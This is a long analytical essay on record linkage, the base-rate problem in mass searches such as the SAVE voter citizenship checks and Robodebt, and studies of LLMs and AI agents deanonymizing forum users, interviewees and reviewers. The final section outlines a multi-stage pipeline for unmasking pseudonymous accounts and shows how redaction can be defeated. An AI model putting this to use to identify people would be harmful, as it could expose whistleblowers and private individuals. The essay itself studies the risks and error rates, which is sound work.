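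More cautious methods link fewer people. In the 1910–1920 test, the name-and-age method linked 23% of men, its stricter version 17%, and the statistical model about 8%. Among the veterans, methods with 5% to 10% false links found only 10% to 30% of the true matches. Even between the two transcriptions of the 1940 census, which contain exactly the same people, the algorithms linked only 43% to 67% of them. Almost all those links were right, and more than half of the failures came from names that weren't unique.

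Humans did no better with the same information. When two people linked the veterans using only names, birth years and birthplaces, they found about 63% of the matches, and about 25% of their links were false. The errors were mostly due to the limited information in those fields, so a more skilled reader would not have done much better. More informative fields help more than a better reader does. When Bailey and colleagues rejected links with conflicting middle initials, false links from the uncommon-names method fell from 25% to 20%, while the share of boys linked fell only from 28% to 26%.

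### What language models changed

Language models help most when two records describe the same thing in different words. A standard measure of spelling similarity gives Robert and Roberta a score of 0.97 out of 1 but Robert and Bob only 0.50. A language model can link Robert and Bob because it was trained on text in which Bob is usually short for Robert.

*EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) builds a linkage method on this knowledge. A small model turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method finds the 30 records with the closest embeddings. A second search finds the 30 records that share the most short runs of letters, which can find matches despite typing errors. Another model then compares the original record with each candidate and picks the best match. This largely removes the need for blocking. In one test, blocking on surname lowered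 accuracy from 99% to 96%.

The first version, from early 2026, matched 99% of political candidates to the right voter record, compared with 23% for the older program fastLink. It also matched 84% of foreign party names to their English translations, compared with 10% for fastLink. But every record in these tests had a true match, and the method always returned exactly one answer, so it couldn't report that someone wasn't in the file.

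In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Dasanaike reports an October test of a revised version that could leave records unmatched. The task was to find 2,000 North Carolina voters in a file of a million, using only their names and birth year. All 2,000 had changed address between 2023 and 2025. In a second run, Dasanaike removed the true match for one voter in five. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)), and the share of voters with no true match whom each method linked to somebody else.

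| Method | F1 when everyone is in the file | Missing voters falsely linked |
|---|---|---|
| EnsembleLink | 97.5% | 6.5% |
| Splink (Fellegi–Sunter) | 97.4% | 8.8% |
| fuzzylink (uses GPT-5.2) | 97.1% | 1.0% |
| Spelling similarity alone | 96.9% | 4.5% |
| fastLink (Fellegi–Sunter) | 96.7% | 1.8% |

On clean official records, language models improved the scores very little. fastLink did far better here than on the political candidates, probably because the candidate records had the whole name in one field. The last column matters most to someone searching for people who may not be in the file. Suppose an agency looks for 1,000 people and only 100 are in the file. At these rates, EnsembleLink would find about 94 of those 100 and link about 59 of the other 900 to strangers, so only 61% of its links would be right. About 91% of fuzzylink's links would be right.

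The OpenSanctions test shows a larger gain. Smith and colleagues asked language models whether pairs of records from the database described the same person, company or other entity. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 of 99.0%, against 91.3% for OpenSanctions' own rules. The rules wrongly accepted about 62% of non-matching pairs and GPT-4o about 4%, though OpenSanctions deliberately sets a low cutoff because its analysts check the results. Two newer models scored lower than GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95.7%, mostly because it missed more true matches.

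### Why the scores may not carry over

High benchmark scores can depend on how researchers choose the pairs. In the OpenSanctions data, 77% of pairs match, so a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 87%. A third of the pairs are the automatic merges described above, which match by construction. Ordinary searches, by contrast, have many wrong candidates for each right one. The non-matching pairs in this test are unusually hard, though, because earlier software had removed the obvious ones. That software also removed true matches with no similar name or identifier, so the recall figures don't count them as missed.

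The instructions matter too. Smith and colleagues told the models to look for contradictions, to treat missing fields as normal, and to answer yes if they found no conflict. This makes sense when most pairs match. In a messy file where a record may contain little more than a name, the same instructions would link one John Smith to every other John Smith whose record doesn't contradict his.

Dasanaike also ran harder tests on less tidy data. In matching names in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English versions, EnsembleLink had an F1 of 75.9%, compared with 5.5% for fastLink. But when the right name was missing, EnsembleLink linked 34% of records to a wrong one, and fuzzylink linked 29%. In two catalogues of computer products, EnsembleLink falsely linked 73% and 53% of the items that had no match. The figures for fuzzylink were 3% and 8%, so its larger model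 seems to help it avoid false links.

Setting the cutoff also requires labelled examples. Dasanaike chose most of the cutoffs using voters whose true matches were known. With a fixed cutoff, EnsembleLink's F1 in the test with missing voters fell from 96.1% to 89.2%, because it linked too many voters who had no true match. Someone combining stolen or purchased files may have no labelled examples.

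AI agents can do some of the checking that Fellegi and Sunter left to humans. Dasanaike had one, Claude Code, search the web to check 100 of EnsembleLink's matches between names in different languages, half of them from the least certain quarter. The agent reached no verdict on about a third, mostly obscure names or names that several people or places shared. It was right on more than nine in ten of the rest, and the whole check cost at most a few dollars. Agents could therefore be an affordable replacement for human review at the scale of Brazil's birth records. Searching the web adds evidence from outside the two files, which is also how the genealogists did so well, but it helps least with people who have left little trace online.

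### Whose records go wrong

Linkage errors are more common for some groups than others. In Bailey's data, nearly all the algorithms made more false links for boys whose parents had shorter names. In the 1940 census, people with longer names tended to have more schooling and higher wages, so the errors probably affected poorer families more.

Missed matches are also more common in some groups than in others. Bailey and colleagues cite one very cautious set of links between the 1870 and 1880 censuses that covered 12% of white people born in the United States, 6% of African Americans and 3% of white immigrants. Part of the reason is that transcribers disagree more often about foreign names. Women are often missing altogether. Both teams of economists linked only men, because most women changed their surname when they married. *Early life exposure to cigarette smoking and adult and old-age male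 mortality* left women out because its death records didn't distinguish married names from birth names.

Language models should narrow some of these gaps, especially for names in other scripts, but they can't recover a maiden name that neither file contains.

Missed matches can make the linked group unrepresentative, while false matches mix in facts about strangers. If a study of how closely sons' incomes follow their fathers' has 30% false links, and the wrongly linked fathers' incomes are unrelated to the real fathers', the measured relationship will be about 30% too weak. Family background will then seem to matter less than it does. Bailey and colleagues found that linkage errors had weakened this estimate by up to 29%. Once they removed the false links, the algorithms' estimates no longer differed significantly, which suggests that false matches did more harm than missed ones.

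Abramitzky and colleagues found that different algorithms and human linkers all gave similar estimates in their Iowa data, which they consider reassuring. The choice of method mattered little there. But all the methods relied on the same few fields, so their estimates could agree and still be wrong, as happened with the two big vaccine surveys.

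## Searching a whole population for rare cases

The matching methods above start from a known person and look for the same person in another file. A search can also start from a description, such as "noncitizen on the voter roll" or "person planning an attack", and test everyone against it. Because almost no one fits such a description, even a very low false positive rate can flag more people wrongly than correctly.

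### The base-rate problem

The base rate is how common the thing searched for is in the population searched. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the share of the population that the system flags correctly. The bottom line is that share plus the share it flags by mistake.

If 1,000 people in a country of 300 million were plotting attacks, a test that caught 99% of them and flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people. Only about 0.3% of the people flagged would be plotters, even though this test is far better than any real one is likely to be.

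The test still narrows the search considerably. About one person in 300 on its list is a plotter, compared with one in 300,000 in the whole population. A positive result multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by r/f, here 990, just as agreement on a surname multiplies the odds that two records match by m/u in record linkage. A second, independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 990 again. It keeps about 980 of the plotters and only 300 of the innocent people, so precision rises to about 77%. A third such test would leave about 970 plotters and, on average, less than one innocent person.

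A mass search is still possible when the base rate is low, but it needs a great deal of evidence about each person. Extra tests also miss some true cases. The loss is trivial when each test has 99% recall, but two tests with 50% recall would together miss three-quarters of the plotters.

### Does AI make the second test cheap?

AI makes a second look cheap. The AI agent that Dasanaike used to check 100 name matches on the web cost at most a few dollars, so 300,000 checks would cost roughly $10,000. A government could also afford human checks. The Office of Senator Padilla (2026) passed on an anonymous whistleblower's allegation that US immigration officers each had to investigate 40 suspected unlawful voters a day, which allows about 12 minutes per person. At that pace, 30 officers could check 300,000 people in a year, though they could establish very little about a suspected plotter in 12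 minutes.

Independence is harder to get. It means that an innocent person who fails the first test is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second. Tests that use the same records aren't independent. Suppose that 1% of the innocent people on the first list are there because of false records, and the second test uses those records too. It will flag those 3,000 people again, along with about 300 other innocent people, and precision will be 23% instead of 77%. If the share is 20%, precision will be 1.6%.

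An LLM that rereads a file after another system can catch that system's errors of reasoning, such as confusing two people with the same name. It usually can't tell that a plausible statement in the file is false, and neither can a second LLM. A better test would compare the statement with a new observation or with a record that somebody else made for a different purpose. Wide access to data helps most with this kind of test, because it gives an AI agent more places to look for independent evidence.

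### SAVE and the search for noncitizen voters

Since 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has helped states search their voter rolls for noncitizens, who cannot legally vote in federal elections. It uses SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which Congress created in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. The D.C. Circuit's appeals ruling in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes how SAVE changed. The old version mainly searched DHS immigration records, and officials had to look people up one at a time using an immigration number. In 2025, DHS linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole voter rolls with full or partial Social Security numbers. It later added passport data from the State Department.

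The new version works in stages, according to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026). SAVE first looks for the voter in the Social Security records. If it finds a match that doesn't confirm citizenship, and a DHS number for the person is available, it searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst reviews the cases that are still unconfirmed.

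Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration doesn't require them to report the change, so its records may still list them as noncitizens. One Virginia voter whose case came up in the lawsuit tried and failed to correct the entry before the November 2025 elections. DHS, which runs the search, holds some of the most accurate citizenship records, including correct ones for these voters. But ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that SAVE could not search those records without the person's DHS number, which officials can't always find.

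Other citizens may have no such record. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the most common errors in manual reviews involve people born abroad as citizens who never obtained official proof, and people who automatically became citizens through a parent as children but didn't update their files.

### What the counties found

ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from county election offices in Missouri and Texas, two of the first states to use the new version.

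| County | Voters flagged | Result of later checks |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 still flagged |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 33 still flagged |
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 citizens, 14 noncitizens, 58 unresolved |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 citizens |
| Duval, Texas | 3 | 3 citizens |

Missouri had run searches on about 6,000 voters whom it already had some reason to suspect. In November 2025, it told counties to stop the flagged voters from voting while it checked them. Election officials recognised neighbours and colleagues on the lists. The second person on Boone County's list had registered at his own naturalisation ceremony, with help from the county clerk's staff. In January, the state sent out much shorter lists and told counties to restore the other voters. It didn't explain the changes, but a federal official had told Missouri that DHS had gained access to passport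 data between two of the state's searches. If the passport data was the main reason the lists shrank, they are a good example of how an independent source can correct errors, because the State Department collects its own evidence of citizenship.

Texas checked its whole roll of more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens. It sent their names to the counties without first comparing them with the records of the state's driving licence agency, which asks for proof of citizenship when people register to vote there. In the 97 counties that had done some checking and replied to reporters, just over 5% of flagged voters had turned out to be citizens. This is a minimum, since many people hadn't answered the letters asking for proof. In Denton County, the share of flagged voters who really are noncitizens could be anywhere from 17% to 86%, because 58 cases are unresolved.

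Reports differ even on how many of the 97 flagged voters in Travis County had already proved their citizenship to the licensing agency. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune put the number at 11, while The Washington Times reports that the county put it at 65.

### The national figures

By September 2026, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as potential noncitizens, according to government figures reported in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

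The best estimate of how many flags were wrong comes from a Bipartisan Policy Center study of four jurisdictions with detailed data, published on 7 December 2026. It found that 22% of the voters whom SAVE flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, reports the result less clearly, writing that SAVE misidentified "at least one in five American voters". That would be 13 million people if it applied to everyone checked, but the figure describes only the voters who were flagged.

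If the 22% rate held nationally, about 6,300 of the 28,635 people flagged were citizens. The false positive rate would be about one in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the plotter example, and precision would be 78%. Nearly all of those errors presumably affect citizens born abroad. If citizens born abroad made up a tenth of the voters checked, the false positive rate among them would be about one in 1,000.

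Precision would also vary with the base rate in each state. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) describes a Utah audit that found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens among more than 2 million voter records. At one error per 10,000 records, a search of that roll would wrongly flag about 200 citizens, so only about a fifth of its flags would be right.

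None of this measures recall, because nobody has checked a sample of the voters whom SAVE confirmed as citizens. In early results reported by ProPublica, SAVE also left 3.1% of voters unresolved because it could not find them or needed more information. At that rate, about 2 million of the 65 million would be unresolved.

DHS got much worse results when it searched the voter rolls of states that had not uploaded them. In July, it said that 250,000 noncitizens were registered to vote in California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. It later indicated to the states that these figures were preliminary (Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026, *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*). The total included 15,903 people in Nevada. DHS had manually reviewed only some of their records, and it said that 185 of them were noncitizens. Nevada replied that its records listed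 all 185 as citizens (Rivas, *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada*). But DHS had sent only voter ID numbers, some of which may have belonged to different people at different times, so the two sides may have been discussing different people.

### The case for SAVE, and the court fight

Officials defend SAVE as a first step. Brian Broderick, who leads the division that runs it, acknowledges it can't always find the latest information about people born abroad, but says states must decide what to do with the results. The Department of Justice argues that SAVE never labels anyone a noncitizen and only indicates when it cannot confirm citizenship. Votebeat reports that Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, asked DHS for corrections in April but also called SAVE "a critically important data set". The Washington Times reports that SAVE had found more than 330,000 dead people on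 the voter rolls by March.

SAVE also seems to compare well with some earlier methods. In 2024, Alabama checked its voter roll against a list of people who had once received noncitizen identification numbers, and made 3,251 voters inactive. At least 2,074 of them were eligible, according to Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained* (2026), which is critical of SAVE, so the method's precision was at most 36%.

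The claim that SAVE is 98% or 99% accurate is much weaker. The Washington Times explains that these figures cover only the manual reviews, and that the agency recently cut its target from 99% to 97%. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that is suing over SAVE, makes the same objection to a 1% error rate that the US housing department took from GAO's *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits* (2017), a government audit. A false positive rate of 2% across 65 million voters would mean 1.3 million wrong flags, and SAVE has produced far fewer.

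The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only test of citizenship but is useful as an initial screen. That seems right, because a search that reduces 65 million names to fewer than 30,000 makes careful checking possible. But Missouri suspended voters before checking them, some Texas counties removed people who didn't answer a letter, and by March DHS had referred more than 20,000 names to its criminal investigators. These uses need much higher precision than an initial screen does.

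On 22 June 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expanded system, ruling that it violated privacy and administrative law. In July, a court in Florida ordered DHS to restore access for four states under an earlier settlement. The appeals court in Washington refused by 2–1 on 4 September to suspend Sooknanan's order, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September, which lets DHS use the system while the appeal continues. The majority wrote that the order prevented checks on individual voters that remain legal close to an election. The three liberal justices dissented, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had ignored the harm to recently naturalised citizens.

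The Supreme Court's reauthorization of SAVE came too late for mass removals from the voter rolls before the November midterms, because federal law bars systematic removals in the 90 days before the election. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, Richer (2026) expected little effect on how elections are run and perhaps a small improvement in the rolls.

AI could help with SAVE's main weakness. Language models are better than earlier software at the kind of record matching needed to find a voter's DHS number in old files with inconsistent names. They could then check the naturalisation record directly. They would help less with someone who became a citizen through a parent and never applied for a document.

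### Crosscheck and Robodebt

Crosscheck, a programme run by Kansas, looked for people registered to vote in two states by comparing first names, last names and dates of birth. Among tens of millions of voters, many people share all three with someone else. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated in *One Person, One Vote* that at most about one voter in 4,000 voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. They also found that one proposed remedy, cancelling the older of two matching registrations, could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. That is roughly the ratio of innocent people to plotters after one test in the invented example.

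Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, produced false debts even when its records were accurate. It took welfare recipients' annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly across the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The government then asked people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

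Robodebt and the Texas voter checks both used the flagged person's reply as the second test, and both could treat silence as confirmation. Such a test is easy to run but provides very little evidence, because someone who has moved house or lost their papers is likely to fail it whether or not the first result was right.

### The argument over data mining for terrorists

The best-known argument against searching populations for terrorists is *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), by Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer who had built record linkage software for casinos, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They criticized predictive data mining, which learns a pattern from past cases and then looks for people who fit it. This works for credit card fraud because banks have huge numbers of examples. Terrorist attacks are rare and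 differ greatly from one another, so Jonas and Harper argued that no reliable pattern exists to learn. While a marketer's false match only wastes a letter, they argued that a search for terrorists would mostly find innocent people, waste investigators' time and threaten civil liberties.

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to use data to follow links from known suspects to other people, such as shared addresses or phone numbers. This helps by raising the base rate. If 10 of 1,000 associates of known suspects are plotters, the base rate is 1%, and the formula gives the test from the invented example a precision of 91%.

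Jensen, Rattigan and Blau had already questioned the statistical part of this argument in *Information Awareness* (2003). They noted that critics usually imagined a system that assesses each person once and in isolation. In their simulation, a system that ranked people, used the links between them and gathered more data only on those near the top was much more accurate and intruded on fewer people. They did not intend this as a defence or a criticism of any real programme. Kim Taipale, a policy researcher, similarly told the US Senate in 2007 that data mining should guide where investigators look and that patterns could come from more common preparatory acts, such as moving money. A National Research Council committee disagreed in 2008, concluding that automatically identifying terrorists through data mining was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal.

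The replies are right that searching in several stages can overcome a low base rate, but only if each stage adds new evidence. A simulation can have this condition built in, so its results may not show that real searches meet it.

LLMs weaken the claim about missing examples, because a model doesn't need thousands of past attackers to recognise a message that describes a planned attack. But this helps only with people who write such messages where the system can read them. Testing the system is still difficult, because there are so few known plotters on which to measure recall. An agency could measure the false positive rate much more easily by running the system on a random sample of the population, since almost everyone in it would be innocent. That rate is enough to limit how accurate the system's flags can be. If it is 0.1% and one person in 300,000 is a plotter, no more than about 0.3%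 of the people flagged by one test would be plotters, even if the system catches every plotter.

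## Identifying anonymous people from what they write

Deanonymization is the attempt to identify one particular unnamed person, such as the owner of a pseudonymous account or the subject of a redacted record, rather than to find anyone who fits a description, as in the previous section. The evidence that combining scattered data works is strongest for this task.

Researchers showed long before LLMs that a few ordinary facts can single a person out. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans have a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings that Netflix had published to public profiles on the film site IMDb. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. To name someone from a unique record,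 an attacker also needs a second source that links the same facts to a name, and these attacks needed data in neat tables. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, argue that most pseudonymous accounts stayed safe because doing the same with ordinary writing took hours of skilled work.

### From posts to a name

Lermen and colleagues built a four-stage system. First, an LLM reads everything an account has posted and extracts facts about its owner, such as a job, a city, hobbies and opinions. The system then turns these facts into an embedding and searches for the people whose embeddings are closest. Next, an LLM reasons about the shortlist and either picks one person or declines to answer. The last stage, calibration, scores how likely each match is to be right, so the attacker can discard the doubtful ones. Record linkage programs have long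 done something similar to the last three stages, but someone had to fill in the data fields first.

The test used 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check their identities. An LLM removed names, links and usernames from summaries of their posts. An AI agent with web search then named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On 36 people who had asked for career advice on Reddit, the agent had the same precision but correctly identified only nine, probably because many of them never mentioned an employer or a project.

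The researchers also ran larger tests in which the system chose from a fixed set of candidates. In one, it searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. Another split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles, one from the main film forum and one from smaller forums, for the system to match. A third split Reddit users' comments by date, with a year's gap between the halves. The older method in the table is adapted from the Netflix attack.

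| Test | Older method, recall at 99% precision | LLM system, recall at 99% precision | LLM system, recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Film forums | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit, before and after | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

The older method did badly partly because the researchers had to reduce free text to a form it could use, such as 332 yes-or-no facts about a person's career. But reasoning clearly helped too, since recall in the LinkedIn test was only 4.4% at 99% precision with embeddings alone.

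The 45.1% figure is less certain than it looks because it rests on about 445 correct matches and only four wrong ones. One or two more high-confidence mistakes could have changed it a lot. A separate analysis in the same paper gives 33% for the same number of candidates and the same precision.

The film result is weak because the system had only film reviews to work from, and nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, it identified 3.1% of those users, compared with 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more films in both places.

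### More candidates

Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with different numbers of Hacker News accounts. The table shows recall at 90% precision.

| Candidates | Full system | Embeddings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 27% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45% | 12% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27% | 0% |

The extrapolated figures come from a straight line fitted to the measured ones:

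recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Every tenfold increase in candidates therefore lowers the success rate by about nine percentage points. This decline is surprisingly slow, and the measured part is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on a small pool. The figure for 100 million is much weaker evidence, because 100 million is over 1,000 times the largest pool tested. A random 100 million people would also differ more from one another than programmers do, which might make the task easier, but most of them would have written far less in public.

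### When most targets have no match

In all these tests, the right person was always among the candidates. A real attacker often can't know that. Lermen and colleagues deal with this by extending the base-rate formula to cover two kinds of wrong answer:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

- π is the share of targets who have a match among the candidates.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is recall among those targets.
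- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of them for whom it picks the wrong candidate.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets *without* a match for whom it names anybody at all.

Using the Reddit profiles split by date, the researchers estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, a version of the system without its final sorting step would find about 9% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed would be correct. If that estimate is right, the system would largely overcome the base-rate problem.

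But the test was too small to show it. With a recall of 9% and π at 0.0001, a precision of 90% requires an FPIR of at most

0.0001 × 0.09 / 9 = 0.000001

or one false identification per million targets. The researchers had only about 5,000 targets without a match. Had the system named somebody for even one of them, the estimated precision would have been about 4%, so it must have named nobody. Zero errors in 5,000 attempts is an impressive result, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 0.06%, and precision would then be only about 1.5%. If one target in ten has a match, the same worst case still leaves a precision of about 94%. So the system looks reliable for an attacker with good reason to think that the target is in the pool, and unproven for one who is trawling.

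### Are these people typical?

Lermen and colleagues accept that people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide and probably share more than owners of truly pseudonymous accounts. Real attacks may therefore correctly identify a smaller share of their targets. The authors argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to those attacks, because a cautious system should not guess more often when a person reveals less.

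A later study supports this argument but also shows its limits. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had an LLM write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, then asked AI models to identify those people. The five best of 15 set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of them. In answers marked as high confidence, the models correctly identified an average of 51% of the professors, and 90% of those answers were right. For actors, they identified 6%, and 48% of the answers were right.

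Those figures work out to about six confident wrong names per 100 interviews in both groups. Precision still fell by almost half because there were so few right guesses. Professors have publication lists and university pages that together identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with a whole cast.

Wen and Li also tested redaction on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. Masking named entities, such as people and places, with standard software lowered the average success rate only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified 85% of the people. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases that the software doesn't mask, such as a description of a job together with a project and how long it lasted. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34%, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

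### Records that really were anonymous

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, with some details redacted. Three teams have since tried to identify the participants.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned a published work. An AI agent matched six of them to specific publications, some of which were dissertations, which have a single author. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists and believe they identified nine. Their agent also named two others whose careers contradicted the interview. Wen and Li tried all 1,250 interviews, mostly with a small model, and counted 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is far below the 47% to 48% in their invented interviews, though a stronger model would probably have found more.

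Nobody outside Anthropic can check these names. Wen and Li counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This removes random errors, but a wrong name that the model gives every time would still count as a match.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, studied search histories that AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. They chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. With an AI agent, they found ten people whose public records fitted the histories. This one-in-four rate is high, but it applies only to histories chosen because they were rich in clues.

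People in court records have been much harder to identify. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tried to name the people in 7,673 anonymized rulings by Switzerland's highest court, which helped check the guesses. Their models identified one person. The successful models were very small by today's standards, though, and the researchers tried GPT-4, the strongest model they had, on only 50 rulings, where its response was that the name wasn't in the text. GPT-4 did much better on seven rulings in which the researchers had already identified the person by hand. When it could search the relevant news articles, mixed with 1,000 irrelevant ones, it identified five of the seven people, though it gave only one full name.

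*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 127 other court cases. The right person was among the system's ten best guesses in 28% to 37% of cases, compared with about 8% for random guessing. The share rose to around 60% only when the system also had access to the original document.

These failures are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do with web search, but they show that identification depends heavily on a second source. If no newspaper wrote about a defendant, that person may be impossible to identify from the ruling, however well a model reads it.

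### Naming an author from one text

In the newest study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it. The models had no web search, so they could use only what they had learned in training.

The best test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had ever been public. One researcher, who had helped run the conference, did this part of the work alone so that nobody else saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, this rose to 76% when the model could choose from the conference's public list of reviewers.

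On Reddit, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent comments. The rate was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year and 2% for people who hadn't posted there. It got the username right at least once for 26% of the 860 users. A username doesn't by itself identify a person, so this result matters most for someone who has a well-known account and writes from a second one.

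The models seem to recognise people by subject at least as much as by style. For 34 new papers on language technology, Claude Opus 5.5 could name an author 12% of the time from a few keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Journal reviewers were also easier to identify when they cited their own work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of those who did and 17% of those who didn't.

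A model's stated confidence also helps show which of its answers are likely to be right. On the texts from public sources, 87% of the answers Fable 5.2 gave with at least 25% confidence were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of 80% or more. That risk is small for someone investigating a single post, but at the same rate, a run through a million comments would confidently name the wrong person about 3,000 times.

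Success depended heavily on how much of the author's writing the model had read. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the name of each conference reviewer and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person. It correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. Rewriting a text with AI partly protects the author's anonymity. It cut the success rate of two other models on a smaller set of private reviews from about 41% to about 15%, but had much less effect on stories and papers.

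### Inferring facts without a name

An attacker can learn a good deal about somebody without identifying them. In 2023, Staab and colleagues used LLMs to infer the age, sex and location of Reddit users from their comments. Lermen and colleagues describe a later system by Du and colleagues that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with a reported accuracy of 85% to 92%. If each attribute is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, only about half of profiles with six attributes will be entirely correct (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

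Rare attributes are harder to infer reliably because of the base-rate problem. If 2% of users had a medical condition, and a system correctly classified 90% of those with it and 90% of those without it, about 84% of the users it flagged would not have the condition.

Better figures are hard to get because the true answers are private. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports a lack of real-world datasets for this research. Mireshghallah and Li's *Position* (2025) found that only 5.8% of the privacy research it surveyed dealt with inferring attributes indirectly, and much of that concerned older techniques.

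Wrong inferences about a person's attributes matter less when an LLM is trying to identify the person than when it is only profiling them. If an LLM infers that an anonymous writer is a nurse in Leeds who keeps snakes, and the nurse actually lives in Bradford, the other details may still lead to the right person. The LLM can then correct the city from that person's public profile, which it couldn't do without identifying them.

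### Lower cost or greater ability?

Lermen and colleagues think that LLMs mostly make deanonymization cheaper, since a skilled investigator could have spotted the same clues. Ko and colleagues' rerun of the Netflix attack on 1,000 users supports this. With eight ratings per person, the old method identified 98% to 99% of people and GPT-5 identified 99%. With only two, GPT-5 identified 79%, the old method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. So on data already in tables, LLMs did better than the old method only when clues were scarce, and even then not all of them did. But the LLMs needed only general instructions, whereas experts had to design the original attack.

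Li's attempts on the Anthropic interviews cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes each. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per account, so trying all 89,000 of their Hacker News accounts would cost between $89,000 and $356,000. If the results matched those for the 338 test profiles, the attempts would produce about 60,000 right names and 6,600 wrong ones, but they would probably be less accurate because the test profiles were easier. No police force or company would have paid people to spend hours on each account. The saving makes little difference for a single important target, such as a whistleblower whom a government badly wants to find, because the government could already afford an investigator.

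The results from single texts look more like greater ability. An experienced researcher might recognise a few close colleagues from their unsigned reviews, but surely couldn't tell who wrote most of the reviews at a conference with 3,342 reviewers. This ability is also growing quickly. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

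Deleting old posts can keep them out of a web search if nobody kept a copy, but it doesn't remove what an existing model learned from them. People who have published very little remain hard to identify from what a model has learned. Even when Desai and colleagues let Fable 5.2 reason for as long as it could, it named the writer for only 8% of the comments from unfamiliar Reddit accounts.

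## Finding the relevant documents in very large collections

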